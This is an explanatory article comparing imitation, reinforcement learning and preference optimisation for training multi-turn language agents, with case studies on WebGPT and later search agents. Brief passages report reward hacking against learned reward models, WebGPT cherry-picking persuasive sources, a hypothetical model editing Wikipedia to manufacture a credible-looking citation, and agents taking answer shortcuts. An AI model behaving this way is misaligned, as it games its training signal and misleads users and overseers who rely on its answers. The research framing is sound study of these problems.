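# Training language agents for long interactive tasks: reward models, preference optimisation and filtered imitation compared

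## Three ways to train a language agent, and what many turns change

A language agent is a language model that works on a task by taking many actions in sequence. It runs a command, opens a web page or asks a customer a question, reads the result, and acts again until it finishes or gives up. Its developers mostly judge it by how the whole attempt ends, such as whether the program runs or the customer gets the refund.

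Pre-training on large amounts of text gives a language model its language and much of its knowledge, but little practice at carrying one job through forty steps. Developers supply that practice with three families of methods. Imitation trains the model to reproduce good attempts. Reinforcement learning has the model make its own attempts, scores them, and makes the behaviour behind high scores more probable. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the model on pairs of attempts, one better than the other, without a separate scoring model. For language models, researchers developed much of this on single replies, where the model answers one prompt and someone grades the answer. An agent's outputs each depend on the ones before, which causes much of the difficulty of training agents.

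To see how the methods differ, suppose a model tries eight times to fix the same bug, and unit tests run after each attempt. Two attempts pass and six fail.

### The agent loop

Each attempt runs as a loop. The agent reads the instruction and writes an output, often some reasoning followed by a command. The environment (a shell, a website, a person) replies. The reply joins everything the model has read so far, and the model writes its next output. One output together with its reply is a turn; the full record of an attempt, from the instruction to the last turn, is a trajectory. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction, write it as an alternating sequence of inputs and responses. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the inputs are observations $o_t$ and the responses are actions $a_t$:

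$$\tau = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_T, a_T)$$

The state $s_t$ is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the files on the disk, the contents of a database and what the customer actually wants. The agent rarely sees the whole state. It sees observations such as printouts and error messages, and has to act based on the history $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the model, with weights $\theta$, treated as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. After the action, the state becomes $s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the next observation comes from this new state.

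The probability of a whole trajectory is therefore the product of the policy's probabilities for the agent's actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. Training can change only the policy's probabilities, so all three methods compute the loss on the agent's own tokens (the word fragments in which the model reads and writes) and mask out the environment's. The model still reads the environment's error messages, and its next action should depend on them, but it isn't trained to produce them. Without the mask, a model could learn to write the test results itself instead of running the tests.

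Li and colleagues stress that a transcript with many turns does not make a task interactive. In a static test, the conversation is already written and the model adds only the next reply. In an interactive task, the model's reply changes what it reads later. For example, a clarifying question can reveal a missing requirement, and a bad edit can cause a new compiler error. Agents work in interactive settings, where a model can do poorly even if it does well on fixed transcripts.

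### Copying good attempts

The simplest method is to copy. Someone collects trajectories from an expert, who may be a person or a stronger model, and training raises the probability of each action the expert took, given the history at that point:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid h_t^i)$$

Researchers call this behaviour cloning or, for language models, supervised fine-tuning. It uses the same log loss as ordinary text prediction, but computes it only on the agent's tokens.

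Expert demonstrations of long tasks are slow to produce. Filtered imitation, also called filtered behaviour cloning or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, doesn't need them. The model makes the attempts, a filter discards the failures, and the model trains on the rest with the same loss. Of the eight attempts at the bug, the filter keeps two. The model learns nothing from the other six, although they contain some information about what not to try. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, noted in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that, for single answers, the method never penalises wrong responses and reinforces all correct ones equally. Over many turns, the method also reinforces mistakes made during a successful run. If one of the two successful runs spent twenty turns editing the wrong file before it found the bug, the model learns to copy those twenty turns too.

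### Scoring attempts and reinforcing the better ones

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that. OpenAI described what became the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for a first round of imitation training. They also ranked four to nine model answers for each of some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

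The Bradley-Terry model connects the rankings to the numbers. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it sets

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a coin toss; a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training the reward model consists of minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs. Only the difference between two scores enters, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing, a fact on which DPO depends. The scores can be no better than the comparisons, and those are noisy. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group 69.6% of the time.

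Then comes the reinforcement learning proper. The policy should score well without wandering off:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The reward model was trained on outputs roughly like the reference policy's, so its scores are less reliable when the policy moves far from the reference. A larger $\beta$ penalises that movement more heavily.

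OpenAI optimised this objective with PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation. PPO works with advantages: how much better an action turned out than a second network, the critic, had predicted. It then compares the action's probability under the current policy with its probability when the attempt took place, as a ratio $\rho_t$, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

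*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that maximising the objective without a limit leads to excessively large updates. Clipping removes the incentive for them. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, for example, raising a good action's probability no longer improves the objective once the action is 20% more probable than it was before the update.

Unlike an agent's task, each episode in the InstructGPT set-up ended after a random customer prompt, an answer and a score, and the answer did not affect the next prompt. Specialists call this a bandit problem, and much of what people know about RLHF comes from bandit problems.

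The critic is expensive, since it is typically another large network to train and store. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, replaces it with a comparison among siblings. The policy makes $G$ attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is its reward $R_i$ measured against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

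The two passing attempts at the bug get a reward of 1 and the six failures get 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. The rest of the method resembles PPO and uses the same clipped ratio, but the KL penalty is in the loss instead of the reward.

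The figure of 0.433 uses the population formula, which divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by seven instead of eight gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention, as well as on group size and the diversity of rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation at all has a more serious effect. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it gives more weight to tasks on which nearly every attempt succeeds or nearly every attempt fails. If only one of the eight attempts had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, whereas if four had passed, each of those four would have had +1. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task provides no training signal.

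### Human preferences and automatic checks

GRPO works the same way wherever its rewards come from. If they come from a reward model fitted to human preferences, the procedure is RLHF. They may also come from a checker, a program such as the unit tests above that decides whether an attempt succeeded. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines GRPO in this second form, with a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Many agent studies train on rewards from a checker. Their results are not evidence about RLHF, because human preferences enter only through whoever wrote the tests.

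*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a project that used both kinds of reward and explains why. DeepSeek used rules for mathematics, code and logic, comparing the final answer with the known one or running the program on test cases. An early version trained by GRPO on such rewards alone, with 16 answers per question, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for these tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy finds ways to score high without doing what the score was meant to reward. It did use them for general helpfulness and safety, which rules could not judge, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. Another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, judged the 66,000 pairs in the helpfulness data in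 place of human labellers.

A checker such as a set of unit tests may be incomplete from the start, and a policy that trains against it for long enough can learn to exploit the gaps. However, unit tests do not become less accurate as the policy moves away from old data, which is a common concern with reward models.

### Training on pairs

RLHF as OpenAI practised it needs a reward model, a critic, a policy and a reference policy, and a fair amount of care to keep training stable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that learning from preference data requires neither the reward model nor reinforcement learning. The argument has three steps.

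It begins with the KL-penalised objective above, which has a known exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a language model.

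Next, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Last, put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it is the same for both answers and drops out. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can supply. Let $g_\theta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ stand for how far training has raised an answer's probability above its value under the reference policy, on a log scale. Maximising the likelihood of the observed preferences then gives the DPO loss:

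$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The cancellation works only if both answers respond to the same $x$. Two attempts at a long task start from the same instruction but diverge after the first turn, so extending DPO to them requires a separate argument.

From the eight attempts, DPO can form 12 pairs by matching each success with each failure. The other 16 of the 28 possible pairs are ties, which a pass-or-fail label cannot order. The 12 pairs overlap heavily, with each success appearing in six and each failure in two, so they add less data to the two successes than their number suggests. OpenAI ran into this problem with its rankings when it shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. It fixed this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together.

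*DeepSeekMath* writes each method's update as a sum of terms that raise or lower the log-probability of some output. The methods differ in the coefficient on each term and in where the outputs come from. Filtered imitation gives the two successes a coefficient of 1 and the six failures 0. GRPO gives them +1.73 and −0.58, a ratio of three to one. DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the current policy orders it. On the first step, the policy still equals the reference, so all 12 pairs have the same weight. Summed over those pairs, the coefficient on each success is three times as large as the coefficient on each failure, and opposite in sign. These are the same proportions as in GRPO, ignoring any correction for length. After that step, GRPO samples eight new attempts from the updated policy, while DPO in its basic form keeps training on the same 12 pairs.

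DeepSeek compared several of the methods on a 1.3-billion-parameter model and two mathematics benchmarks. Early in training, filtered imitation worked about as well on attempts from the starting model as on fresh attempts from the current policy, but later the fresh attempts gave clearly better results. GRPO did better still. DeepSeek credits this to GRPO's graded rewards and penalties, which is plausible, but the GRPO runs also took their scores from a trained reward model, while the imitation runs used a plain correctness rule, so the source of the scores could also explain the gap.

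Lambert reaches a similar view of DPO. It performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several controlled comparisons, and the most common explanation is that it trains on pairs of answers from earlier or other models. He also notes that the loss rewards only a growing gap between the chosen and rejected answers. In practice, the probability of both tends to fall, with the rejected one falling faster. Researchers don't understand well where the lost probability goes.

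DPO and RLHF start from the same data and aim at the same optimum, and passing preferences through a reward model can only lose information, yet using one still helps. Swamy's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Efficient Interactive Learning* (2026), tests several explanations and finds most support for the idea that judging an output is often simpler than producing one. A simple reward model is easier to learn from limited data, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are best for some simple reward model. When Swamy shortened a summarising task to two-word summaries, about a tenth of the usual length, the advantage of online training shrank to at most about one percentage point in win rate. If the gap depends on length, it should be large for agents, though results from summaries may not carry over to a fifty-turn repair job.

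### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each turn right 98% of the time and cannot repair its errors. It would complete a 10-turn task 82% of the time and a 50-turn task about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). The assumption about repair is harsh, because agents do read error messages and try again. If the agent repaired half its errors, its success rate over 50 turns would rise to about 61%.

That arithmetic holds the error rate at 2% throughout. For a model trained by imitation the rate itself may climb, because a mistake takes the model somewhere the expert never went. The expert who found the right file at once left no example of how to back out of the wrong one. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a theorem, with a racing game and Super Mario Bros. as test cases for their remedies. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of running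 policy $\pi$ for $T$ turns, with a cost between 0 and 1 per turn, and let $\epsilon$ be the rate at which the imitator departs from the expert $\pi^*$ in situations the expert visits. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

The extra term grows with $T^2$ because the agent can make a mistake on any of the $T$ turns, and each mistake can spoil every turn after it. At $T = 50$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the term is 50, which is the largest possible total cost, so the bound rules out no outcome.

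Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, since some problems do behave this way. They cite a sequence-prediction example in which each output depends on the one before. Putting the same numbers into the example's formula gives about 15 expected mistakes in 50 steps, where independent errors would give one. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the imitator act, has the expert label what it should have done in the situations it reached, adds those labels to the data and retrains. When the expert could recover from any single wrong action at a small cost, the extra cost then grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$. DAgger requires an expert to be available throughout training.

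For years many people took the quadratic bound to mean that plain imitation is unfit for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that with the log loss, which is what language models use anyway, this need not follow. The older analysis averages the errors turn by turn and then multiplies. They ask instead how likely a whole trajectory is to contain any disagreement with the expert, and it turns out that the log loss, summed over all turns, controls exactly that. With $J$ now counting reward instead of cost, their result for a deterministic expert is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

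$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the imitator, $n$ the number of expert trajectories, $R$ the most reward a trajectory can earn and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner chooses among. The horizon $T$ does not appear explicitly. If the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, then $R = 1$ and the bound does not depend on length. If every turn can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows linearly with length. This is consistent with the 98% calculation, but the 98% cannot be held fixed as the task gets longer, because longer demonstrations also contain more examples to learn from.

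The result requires that the same parameters serve at every turn, as they do in a language model, that the total reward have a limit, and that the learner's class of policies contain the expert. Agents may fail the last condition, known as realisability, because a small model that imitates a much larger one may be unable to match it however many trajectories it gets. Foster and colleagues leave most of that case open, but they show that the dependence on horizon returns under one natural measure of the mismatch. When the expert's actions involve randomness, the gap shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ rather than $1/n$, and if every turn carries reward, learning anything useful can again take a number of trajectories that grows with the square of the horizon. This applies to filtered imitation, because its "expert" is a language model sampling at random.

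Their experiments match the theory. Longer episodes did not make imitation noticeably worse on a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, but they did on a small language task that required closing a string of brackets in the right order. They suggest this is because longer strings needed a more complex expert network, so the quantity behind $\log|\Pi|$ grew with the length. Real agent tasks are probably closer to the bracket task than to the walking robot, since a longer repair job usually involves more to keep track of and seldom just repeats the same steps.

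### What a long task changes for every method

Fifty turns of work on the bug produce one bit of information at the end, and all three methods apply it to the whole attempt. GRPO gives the same +1.73 to the turn that found the fault and to the turn that deleted a needed file and had to restore it. Credit assignment, the problem of working out which turns deserved the credit, gets harder with every turn added. *DeepSeekMath* had some success on mathematics with a model that scored each step of a solution, which worked better than scoring only the end, but this requires a way to tell a good step from a bad one before the outcome is known.

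An agent's actions also affect which situations it faces next. A model trained on a fixed set of trajectories, whether by imitation or by DPO, learns from the situations encountered by whoever produced them, but then has to act in situations that result from its own actions. This mismatch is called covariate shift, and it affects preference data as much as demonstrations. Online reinforcement learning avoids most of it by training on on-policy data, meaning attempts by the current model. *DeepDiver* (2025), for instance, applied GRPO to agents that search the open web, where what the model reads next depends on its last query.

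Attempts also vary in length far more than single answers do. One repair may take 2,000 tokens and another 20,000 before it runs into a limit. *DAPO* (2025) points out that GRPO averages the loss within each attempt first and then across attempts. If both of those repairs failed, both carry −0.58, but each token of the long one receives a tenth of the penalty. This fits the bias towards longer responses that, according to *OR Else*, a variant called Dr. GRPO sets out to correct. If the loss is instead averaged over all tokens at once, the longest attempts dominate the update, as long successes do in imitation with a summed loss. In DPO, the log-probability of an attempt is a sum over its tokens, so the lengths of the two attempts affect the gap between their log-probabilities.

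Long tasks also limit how many attempts an agent can learn from. The early version of *DeepSeek-R1* trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, about 5.3 million answers in all, graded by a rule. If each had been an agent's attempt that took ten minutes of using websites or waiting for tests, the total running time would have been about a century. Adding machines would not help if a person had to take part in every conversation. Agent studies therefore use far fewer attempts, which makes it more important that some of them succeed. A model that completes a task 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92 groups out of 100. Filtered imitation then has no successful attempts to train on, pass-or-fail labels yield no pairs for DPO, and GRPO's advantages are all zero.

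## Web browsing with human judges: WebGPT, 2021

In December 2021, a few months before the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI tried a similar method on a task that takes many turns. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models to search the web and write paragraph-length answers with references. They used imitation, a reward model, PPO and selection among many attempts at the same task, with paid contractors as judges. DPO did not exist yet. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

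### The browser and the data

The browser was text only. At each turn the model received a summary containing the question, the visible part of the current page and a record of its past actions, and it responded with one command. It could search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. Each turn began with a fresh context, so the summary was the model's only record of earlier turns. Quoting a passage saved it as a reference, with the page's title and domain. Browsing ended when the model issued the stop command or reached a limit on actions (100 in the evaluations) or on the total length of its quotations. The model then received the question and the quotations and wrote its answer. To prevent copying, the browser removed results from Reddit and Quora and blocked any page that shared a run of ten words with the question or the reference answer.

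Fifty-six contractors used a graphical version of the same browser to record 6,209 demonstrations. They also made 21,548 comparisons, each between two model-written answers to the same question. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, or roughly 5,100 hours in total. Five of the contractors supplied about half the data. Labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's labellers did, although WebGPT's procedure was much more elaborate.

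### Three rounds of training and a selection step

Nakano and colleagues first trained the model to imitate the demonstrators' commands. They decided when to stop based on reward-model scores, which usually kept improving after the loss on held-out demonstrations started to rise.

WebGPT then built a reward model from the imitation model to score each answer together with its references. About 16,000 human comparisons were used for training and the rest for evaluation. A tie was treated as a 50% chance of each answer being preferred.

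In the third step, PPO trained the imitation model against that score, which was given once, at the end of each session, with a KL penalty on every token. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, this took 18 rounds of 65,536 actions each, or about 1.2 million actions. Human judges could not have scored that much output, which is the practical reason for using a reward model. After each browsing session, the model also wrote 15 more answers from the same quotations. This roughly doubled PPO's sample efficiency, but it gave the model extra practice only in writing answers.

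In the last step, best-of-n selection, the model makes 4, 16 or 64 separate attempts at a question, and the reward model picks the one to show. This step changes no weights. Nakano and colleagues call it rejection sampling, a name that other papers use for filtered imitation.

### Selection beat PPO

Human judges preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to single answers from the imitation model 68% of the time, and preferred the PPO model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. Combining PPO with best-of-n did little better than best-of-n alone, so the final WebGPT models did not use PPO. By comparison, doubling the number of demonstrations raised the reward-model score by about 0.13, which corresponds to being preferred 53% of the time.

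Nakano and colleagues reported comparisons with human writers only for the best-of-n models. Judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues gave more weight to the comparison with demonstrators. For the Reddit comparison, they removed the references, which made facts harder to check, and hired new contractors with minimal instructions. Differences in style still revealed which answer was which. If preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the other results would imply win rates against the demonstrators of about 37% for imitation and 45% for PPO. On that rough estimate, only best-of-n selection produced answers that judges preferred to the demonstrators'.

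One reason selection beat PPO with the same reward model may be computation, since best-of-64 runs 64 browsing sessions for every question and PPO runs one. The web is also unpredictable, and a model with many attempts can visit many more sites and judge them with hindsight. Nakano and colleagues add that PPO, unlike selection, needs careful tuning, and that the reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitation and best-of-n models, so its scores may have been less reliable on PPO's answers.

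Some arithmetic supports the last point. Picking the best of $n$ attempts moves the distribution of attempts away from the imitation model by a KL divergence of at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which for $n = 64$ is about 3.2 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). OpenAI stopped PPO at about 12 nats per session. PPO had therefore moved much further from the answers on which the reward model had trained, and had less to show for it. As for why the combination added so little, Nakano and colleagues suggest that the two methods exploit the same errors in the reward model, and that PPO makes a model's attempts more alike, which leaves selection less to choose from.

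The 68% and 58% figures don't settle which training method is better, because one of the two methods involves no training. Someone who can run only one attempt per question still gains from PPO. However, tuning the imitation model's training time and sampling temperature removed much of PPO's initial apparent advantage.

### What the judges saw

Labellers compared finished answers with their references, and the reward model received the same material, so neither scored the browsing. A good search raised the score only if it led to a quotation that improved the answer, and ten wasted searches did not lower the score unless the session ran out of actions. PPO's critic could help separate useful commands from useless ones, but it too learned from final scores. The writing phase accounted for slightly more of the variation in those scores than the browsing did, despite taking far fewer steps.

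Labellers could rate how trustworthy each source was, mark how well the references supported each claim, and rate the answers for coherence and irrelevant material before giving an overall preference. Training used only that preference, and merged "much better" with "better". Having the reward model also predict some of the other ratings did not significantly improve its accuracy.

Labellers judged whether a claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it or that it was common knowledge, rather than whether it was true. OpenAI chose this because checking arbitrary claims from scratch is slow and subjective, and a narrower question gets more consistent answers. However, a model can then do well by quoting whatever a labeller will find convincing, even when the wider evidence points the other way. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure rewards such cherry-picking.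 WebGPT could only search and follow links, but they add that a model able to fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a source that looks reliable, and that reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behaviour if the model happened to try it.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the best WebGPT model's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. That beat plain GPT-3 but not people. Some answers relied on very poor sources, including one stating that thought alone can make a wish come true. In a test with 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, questions that took the false belief for granted seemed to draw inaccurate answers more often than neutral or sceptical ones, though the sample was too small to be sure.

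The only defences besides the references were instructions to labellers about trustworthy sources and whatever filtering Bing did. OpenAI warned in its announcement that citations make an answer seem authoritative and that a sufficiently capable model would cherry-pick sources. It hoped that debate, in which models look for evidence both for and against a claim, would help, but the WebGPT experiments did not test this.

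Later data suggest the worry was justified, at least for judges without WebGPT's instructions. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed which of two search-assisted answers ordinary users preferred. Citations that supported a claim raised preference (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations raised it almost as much (0.27), and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Replacing people with a language model does not fix this by itself. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) examined two annotation set-ups in which the model judges could not look up the cited sources, and two of these judges strongly preferred longer answers.

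### Search agents in 2025 and 2026

According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company's successor to WebGPT learned to search, click and scroll through reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Some tasks had known answers and others had rubrics, lists of what a good answer should contain. A reasoning model graded the responses. The card's description of this training doesn't mention pairwise comparisons. *KnowGPO* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with checkable outcomes, such as matching a known answer, as the dominant way to train search agents after pre-training, mostly with one pass-or-fail reward at the end.

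*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern by rewarding only an exact match with the reference answer, without a reward model. It also tested filtered imitation on the same questions, keeping the correct attempts out of five by an instruction-tuned model. Averaged over seven question-answering datasets, filtered imitation with a 7-billion-parameter model got 34.8% of answers exactly right. PPO got 38.5% when it started from the instruction-tuned model and 43.1% when it started from the base model. The 38.5% is the fairer comparison, since the imitation data came from instruction-tuned models. Details of the reinforcement learning mattered as much as the choice of method family. Starting from the base model, GRPO got only 35.0%, and PPO without the mask over retrieved text got 34.3%.

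Checking whether an answer matches a reference string takes much less work than having a labeller judge it for ten minutes, but it reveals even less about how the agent found the answer. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, checked the copy of Wikipedia used in many of these studies and found that it lacked the evidence for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. The Search-R1 method still got 1,697 of those right at least once. In 866 cases some attempts succeeded and others failed, so training probably rewarded lucky recall as if it were good searching. Adding the missing pages raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between training algorithms.

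Researchers still disagree about whether intermediate rewards help. Zhao and colleagues compared the plain outcome reward with three methods that assign credit to individual steps, and the plain reward did best in three of five settings. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) reports overall gains from rewarding useful retrieval along the way. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) found that, for a model with under a billion parameters, exact match alone was the worst of three rewards, even when the model was evaluated on exact match. Partial credit for overlapping words worked better, perhaps because nearly all of a weak model's attempts otherwise get the same score.

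Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, revived a check on sources close to the one WebGPT's labellers made. They split each question into single facts. A fact counts only if the answer names the people or things involved, the text of the cited pages supports it, and it connects to the final answer through other supported facts. A language model does the checking, using the page text. An answer receives a bonus for the facts that count only if it is correct.

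Their main test was BrowseComp, which *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes as 1,266 questions that are hard to solve but have short, easily verified answers. The table gives their results for a 30-billion-parameter model. The context limit is the number of tokens the agent may use at test time. The table also includes figures that Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gathered in *OffSeeker* for other agents and for their own, which they trained with filtered imitation and then DPO.

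| Agent | Training after imitation | Score after imitation | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDive-30B, 64k context | GRPO, correct answer only | 12.2 | 16.0 |
| DeepDive-30B, 64k context | GRPO with citation checks | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| DeepDive-30B, 128k context | GRPO, correct answer only | 20.5 | 18.9 |
| DeepDive-30B, 128k context | GRPO with citation checks | 20.5 | 24.8 |
| OffSeeker-8B | DPO | 10.6 | 12.8 |
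| WebSailor-v2-30B | Reinforcement learning | 24.4 | 35.3 |

The DeepDive rows are the most informative, because only the reward differs between the two versions of GRPO. Both trained with a 64k limit. When that limit was doubled, the agent trained on correct answers alone fell below its imitation starting point, while the one with citation checks improved. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, since an agent can find a right answer by checking only two clues out of five, and an outcome reward encourages it to stop there. The last two rows differ in model size and data, so comparing them does not show whether DPO works better than reinforcement learning. DPO's appeal here is that it needed no live searching during training, whereas Zhou and colleagues spent about $350 on search fees for 50 steps of GRPO, at 20 to 30 minutes a step. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) also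 notes growing concern that BrowseComp's questions and answers have leaked.

The kind of question WebGPT answered has no string to match, so none of this replaces human comparison there. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, found that agents trained on short answers often did badly at long, cited ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model first to imitate filtered attempts by GPT-5, then with GRPO against rubrics. During GRPO training, a language model compares the current model's attempts and writes new rubric items, and a smaller language model scores each answer. The average over four long-form benchmarks rose from 53.9 after imitation to 63.7 after GRPO. On one of the benchmarks, the share of citations that supported their claims rose from 65.3% to 88.6%, although citation quality was part of the reward for the first 650 of 1,900 steps. The rubric score depends only on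 the final answer, as the reward model's score did in WebGPT.

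## Shopping, science and household tasks in text: preference pairs of whole attempts

WebGPT trained a reward model on contractors' comparisons of finished answers, then used that model in training. Once DPO appeared in 2023, researchers could train an agent on comparisons without a reward model. But it was unclear whether DPO's derivation still held when each side of a pair was a whole attempt of perhaps ten turns. Much of the early work used three simulated environments in which a program, rather than a person, scores every attempt, so a "preference" here means only that one attempt scored higher than another.

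### Three simulated environments

WebShop is a mock shopping site with over a million products. The agent receives an instruction to buy something, such as a hair growth treatment in the colour "3pc" for under 40 dollars. It types searches, clicks on links and options, then buys a product. The score depends on how well the purchase matches the requested attributes and price. ScienceWorld is a text laboratory with rooms, devices and substances, where the agent carries out elementary experiments and earns credit for each subgoal it reaches. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores, such as looking at a book under a desk lamp, and scores 1 for completing the chore and 0 otherwise.

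Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, trained agents in all three, with these data:

| Environment | Turns per expert attempt | Training tasks | Test tasks, seen | Test tasks, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 4.9 | 1,938 | 200 | none |
| ScienceWorld | 14.4 | 1,483 | 194 | 241 |
| ALFWorld | 10.1 | 3,321 | 140 | 134 |

The unseen tests change something important. An agent that practised boiling water in ScienceWorld may have to boil lead.

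### Learning from failed attempts

Song and colleagues' method, exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), begins with ordinary imitation of expert attempts. In ScienceWorld, the simulator's own search procedure supplied these attempts. WebShop and ALFWorld came with a few human demonstrations. For WebShop, the researchers also used GPT-4 to generate more attempts and kept those scoring above 0.7. GPT-4 also wrote the reasoning that precedes each action.

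The imitation model then tries every training task once. ETO compares the score of each attempt with the expert's score on the same task, labels the higher-scoring attempt the winner and discards ties. A losing attempt can still earn partial credit. In one example, the imitation model found the right hair treatment but bought it without selecting the "3pc" option, and scored 0.5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, with the model from the start of the round as the reference policy. The improved model can then make new attempts for another round. Song and colleagues used two rounds for WebShop and ScienceWorld and one for ALFWorld.

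The table gives average scores out of 100 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. Filtered imitation here means fine-tuning the model on the expert data and its own successful attempts. Best-of-10 makes ten attempts at each test task and keeps the one with the highest true score.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
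| No training | 17.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Best-of-10 from imitation | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Filtered imitation | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
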